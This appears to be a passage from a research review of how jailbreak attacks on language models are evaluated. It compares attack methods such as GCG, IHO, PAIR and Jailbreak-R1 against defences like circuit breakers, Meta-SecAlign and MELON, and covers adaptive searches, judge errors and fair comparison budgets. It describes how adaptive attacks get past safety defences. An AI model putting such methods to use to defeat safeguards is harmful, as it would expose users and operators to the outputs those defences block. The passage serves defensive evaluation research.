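With circuit breakers, GCG's success rate falls from 53% to zero, but IHO's falls only from 73% to 62%, so testing with GCG alone would wrongly suggest that the defence had removed the problem. Best-of-N and IHO do equally well on the undefended model, so results there don't predict that best-of-N will nearly always fail against the defences. Circuit breakers looks like the better defence under GCG and Jailbreak-R1 but the worse one under IHO, though the difference under IHO is only about four goals.

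The 11-point fall probably understates how much circuit breakers help, because StrongREJECT makes errors on the defended model's output. When the HarmBench classifier is used to score IHO on the held-out goals, the fall is 28 points, a real improvement but much smaller than GCG's results suggest.

GCG's failure seems to come largely from its objective, which rewards an agreeing opening phrase. The same search did far better against circuit breakers when Geisler and colleagues had it score whole replies. Working prompts therefore existed, but the original attack was optimising only for the opening phrase.

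Carlini and colleagues describe a related problem in image research called gradient masking, where a defence distorts the model's gradients. Attacks that follow those gradients fail, even though the harmful inputs still exist. They also point out that researchers developed and tuned current attacks on existing defences, so even a state-of-the-art attack at its default settings may do badly against a new one.

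Nasr and colleagues tested how often this happens with language models. They took 12 published defences, which variously added protective instructions, trained the model on known attacks, filtered text, or relied on information hidden from the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Researchers usually test such defences against a fixed list of old attack prompts, or with a standard search that has a small budget and isn't adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used plenty of computing power to optimise attacks against each defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Meta-SecAlign, for example, had let through 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but a search adapted to it succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they weren't just exploiting the scoring.

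An attacker doesn't always need to know how the defence works. The MELON defence depends partly on a prompt that the attacker can't see. A search that used no knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one that used full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time. Most of the success in that case came from trial and error against the defended system, which is also how a learned generator trains.

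On a subset of the cases, even these stronger automated attacks succeeded only 69% of the time, while the human competition's participants together succeeded every time. A tester relying on the automated search alone would have wrongly passed nearly a third of those cases.

The study shows that the defences can fail, but it doesn't measure how much effort a real attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and gave the search the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider might not see. They also warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because the benchmarks differed.

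Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack than older ones, but they regard this as progress in the average case, with little improvement in the worst case. If the same generator succeeds less often against each new version of a model, that is evidence of improvement in the average case.

### Generators trained on a different target

Training a generator on every target is expensive, so a tester may want to reuse one trained on another model. The IHO paper tested this by running generators against models they weren't trained on, using the held-out goals. The generators transferred well between targets of similar robustness, but poorly from weak models to strong ones. More surprisingly, generators trained on strong models also lost some effectiveness against weak ones, which suggests that they had adapted closely to a particular defence.

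A generator's failures are hard to interpret when it was trained on a different model. Suppose a developer strengthens a model and the success rate of last year's generator drops from 80% to 10%. The model may be much safer, or the generator may no longer suit it. The developer would have to retrain the generator on the new model to find out.

In the exception mentioned earlier, a generator trained on Qwen2.5-32B beat one trained on GLM-5.3-Flash at attacking GLM itself (92.5% to 85.0%). With the same 128 attempts per goal, Jailbreak-R1 reached 22.5% and IHO's untrained generator reached 27.5%.

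The paper's explanation, that Qwen provided more early successes to learn from, is plausible, particularly because the researchers treated every request that GLM's provider rejected as an empty reply. A prompt that nearly worked but triggered the filter would then look as bad as a useless one. Training on Qwen first and then on GLM would test the explanation directly. If early feedback is the only problem, this sequence should produce the best results of all.

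But the difference may also be due to chance. The percentages correspond to 37 and 34 successes out of 40 goals. Even if the two generators had different results on only three goals, and each was equally likely to be the one that succeeded on any of them, one or the other would succeed on all three a quarter of the time. The advantage of both over the untrained generator, which succeeded on 11 goals, is far too large to be due to chance.

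Whatever the reason, this case shows that a generator's failure is weak evidence that no attack would work. The generator trained directly on GLM failed on six goals and the borrowed one on three, so the borrowed one must have found working attacks for at least three of the goals that the first one missed.

### What must a fair comparison hold equal?

A study of Llama 2 13B reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two figures measured different things, because the first attack drew 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising, while GCG got only one per request.

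They also sent Llama 2 7B 160 plain requests with no attack and sampled 50 replies to each at a high temperature. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on this model, with about 50 attempts and a different judge. Any attack that reports its best result from many attempts should therefore have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

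**Target queries** are the obvious thing to equalise across attacks, but it isn't always clear which ones to count. The IHO benchmark gives most attacks 512 replies per goal at test time. IHO had already used about 1,500 per goal in training, so it had roughly four times as many as the others on the training goals. GCG's limit also excludes the many candidate prompts it scores using the target's probabilities. The held-out goals give a cleaner comparison because IHO used no queries on them in training. On those goals, IHO succeeded 72% of the time against circuit breakers, compared with 25% for the best competing attack.

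Equal budgets can also put a method at a disadvantage. To use 512 attempts, the benchmark ran 512 copies of PAIR for one step each, so PAIR could not do the repeated rewriting it relies on. This version still did better on most targets than the default of 30 copies and three steps, but fewer copies with more steps might have done even better.

**Training compute** matters because a method can achieve a higher success rate through more training. The benchmark used Jailbreak-R1 as released but trained IHO separately on each target, so the results don't separate the benefit of IHO's method from the benefit of training on the target. When Yin and colleagues tested PISmith, they controlled for more of this by giving all the trained generators the same starting model, training data and evaluation, though not the same number of training queries.

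Tuning is a form of preparation too. *Claudini* (2026) uses AI coding agents to design new gradient-based attacks and compares them with 25 older methods, each tuned automatically for 100 rounds. The agents' attacks still did better on new test cases.

Methods being compared need to be tested on the same goals, and none should have trained on those goals unless the others had the same chance. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) split their 510 harmful behaviours into 100 for development and 410 for testing, and asked researchers not to tune attacks or defences on the test set. The goals also have to describe real harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that another benchmark had listed as violating OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering only one of them would clearly break the rules.

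The choice of judge and threshold can change the result as much as the choice of attack. At the looser threshold of 0.5, circuit breakers appear to have no effect on IHO, which succeeds on every training goal with or without them, but they reduce Jailbreak-R1's success rate from 100% to 50%. Mazeika and colleagues also found that changing the length of the target's replies could shift success rates by up to 30% under the simple word-matching judges of earlier work.

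Using the same judge doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between two targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both targets actually fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first target, most of the judge's errors are harmful replies it misses, and the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, most are harmless replies it flags as harmful, and the measured rate is 60%. The second target therefore looks less safe, even though both fail equally often.

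When the question is which of two targets is safer, the generator should get the same amount of training on each. A generator trained only on the first target will probably make the second look safer than it is.

### Should everyone use one standard attack?

A standard attack would settle most of these choices in advance, and image research already has one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack, which has no settings for the tester to adjust. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from recent papers. All but two were less robust than the papers had reported, and for 13 of them accuracy under attack fell by more than 10%. Some of those papers had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences. The fixed test helped because it didn't depend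 on how skilfully or eagerly researchers attacked their own work.

The IHO paper proposes using IHO in a similar role for language models. IHO needs only the target's text output, so the same procedure can run on an open model, a model behind a filter, or a commercial system.

The case against a standard attack is that defences fail in different ways. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 image defences whose developers had already tried to attack them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and they concluded that nobody could automate this kind of attack. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) then automated part of it, with a tool that searches for a combination of known techniques to use against each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8%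 more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. This gives some support to both sides, since AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks had missed many examples that a program could find.

*Claudini* takes the automation further and argues that a search of this kind should be the minimum standard for testing a defence. Its agents start with a library of more than 30 known attacks, write a new algorithm, test it under a fixed computing budget and try again. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, the best existing attack succeeded on 48% of held-out requests and the best new one on 80%. But the agents mostly recombined and tuned known techniques, and did much worse without the full library, so a new type of defence might still need a person to think of a new type of attack. The attacks also use the target's gradients, so an outsider couldn't run them directly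 on a closed model.

A standard attack could also stop being informative once developers design defences to pass it. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating automated attacks as a target for defences. The danger is greatest with a fixed list of prompts, because a developer can train the model to refuse every prompt on it. A generator that retrains on each defence is harder to prepare for, since its prompts change when the defence does.

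Even so, IHO always sends a single message of at most 32 tokens, and it can learn only from prompts whose replies score at least 0.35. A defence that replaced every partly harmful reply with the same refusal could leave IHO with almost nothing to learn from, while longer attacks or extended conversations still worked. This would be a black-box version of gradient masking. A developer who tried 20 versions of a defence and kept the one with the lowest IHO success rate might select for this effect by accident.

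Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a "minimal test", so these objections don't count against their proposal, only against relying on a standard attack alone. A standard attack is valuable as a minimal test because each success proves that a defence has a weakness, without anyone spending weeks designing a special attack. Defences that pass can then be given a harder test. Rando and colleagues also argue that narrow, well-defined problems are the best way to make scientific progress, even when they don't match real threats, and a standard attack with fixed rules would provide such a problem.

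The harder test must come after the developer finishes the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data, which is informative only if nobody has used the data to make design choices. If the developer changes the defence in response to the result, the next test needs an attack designed for the new version.
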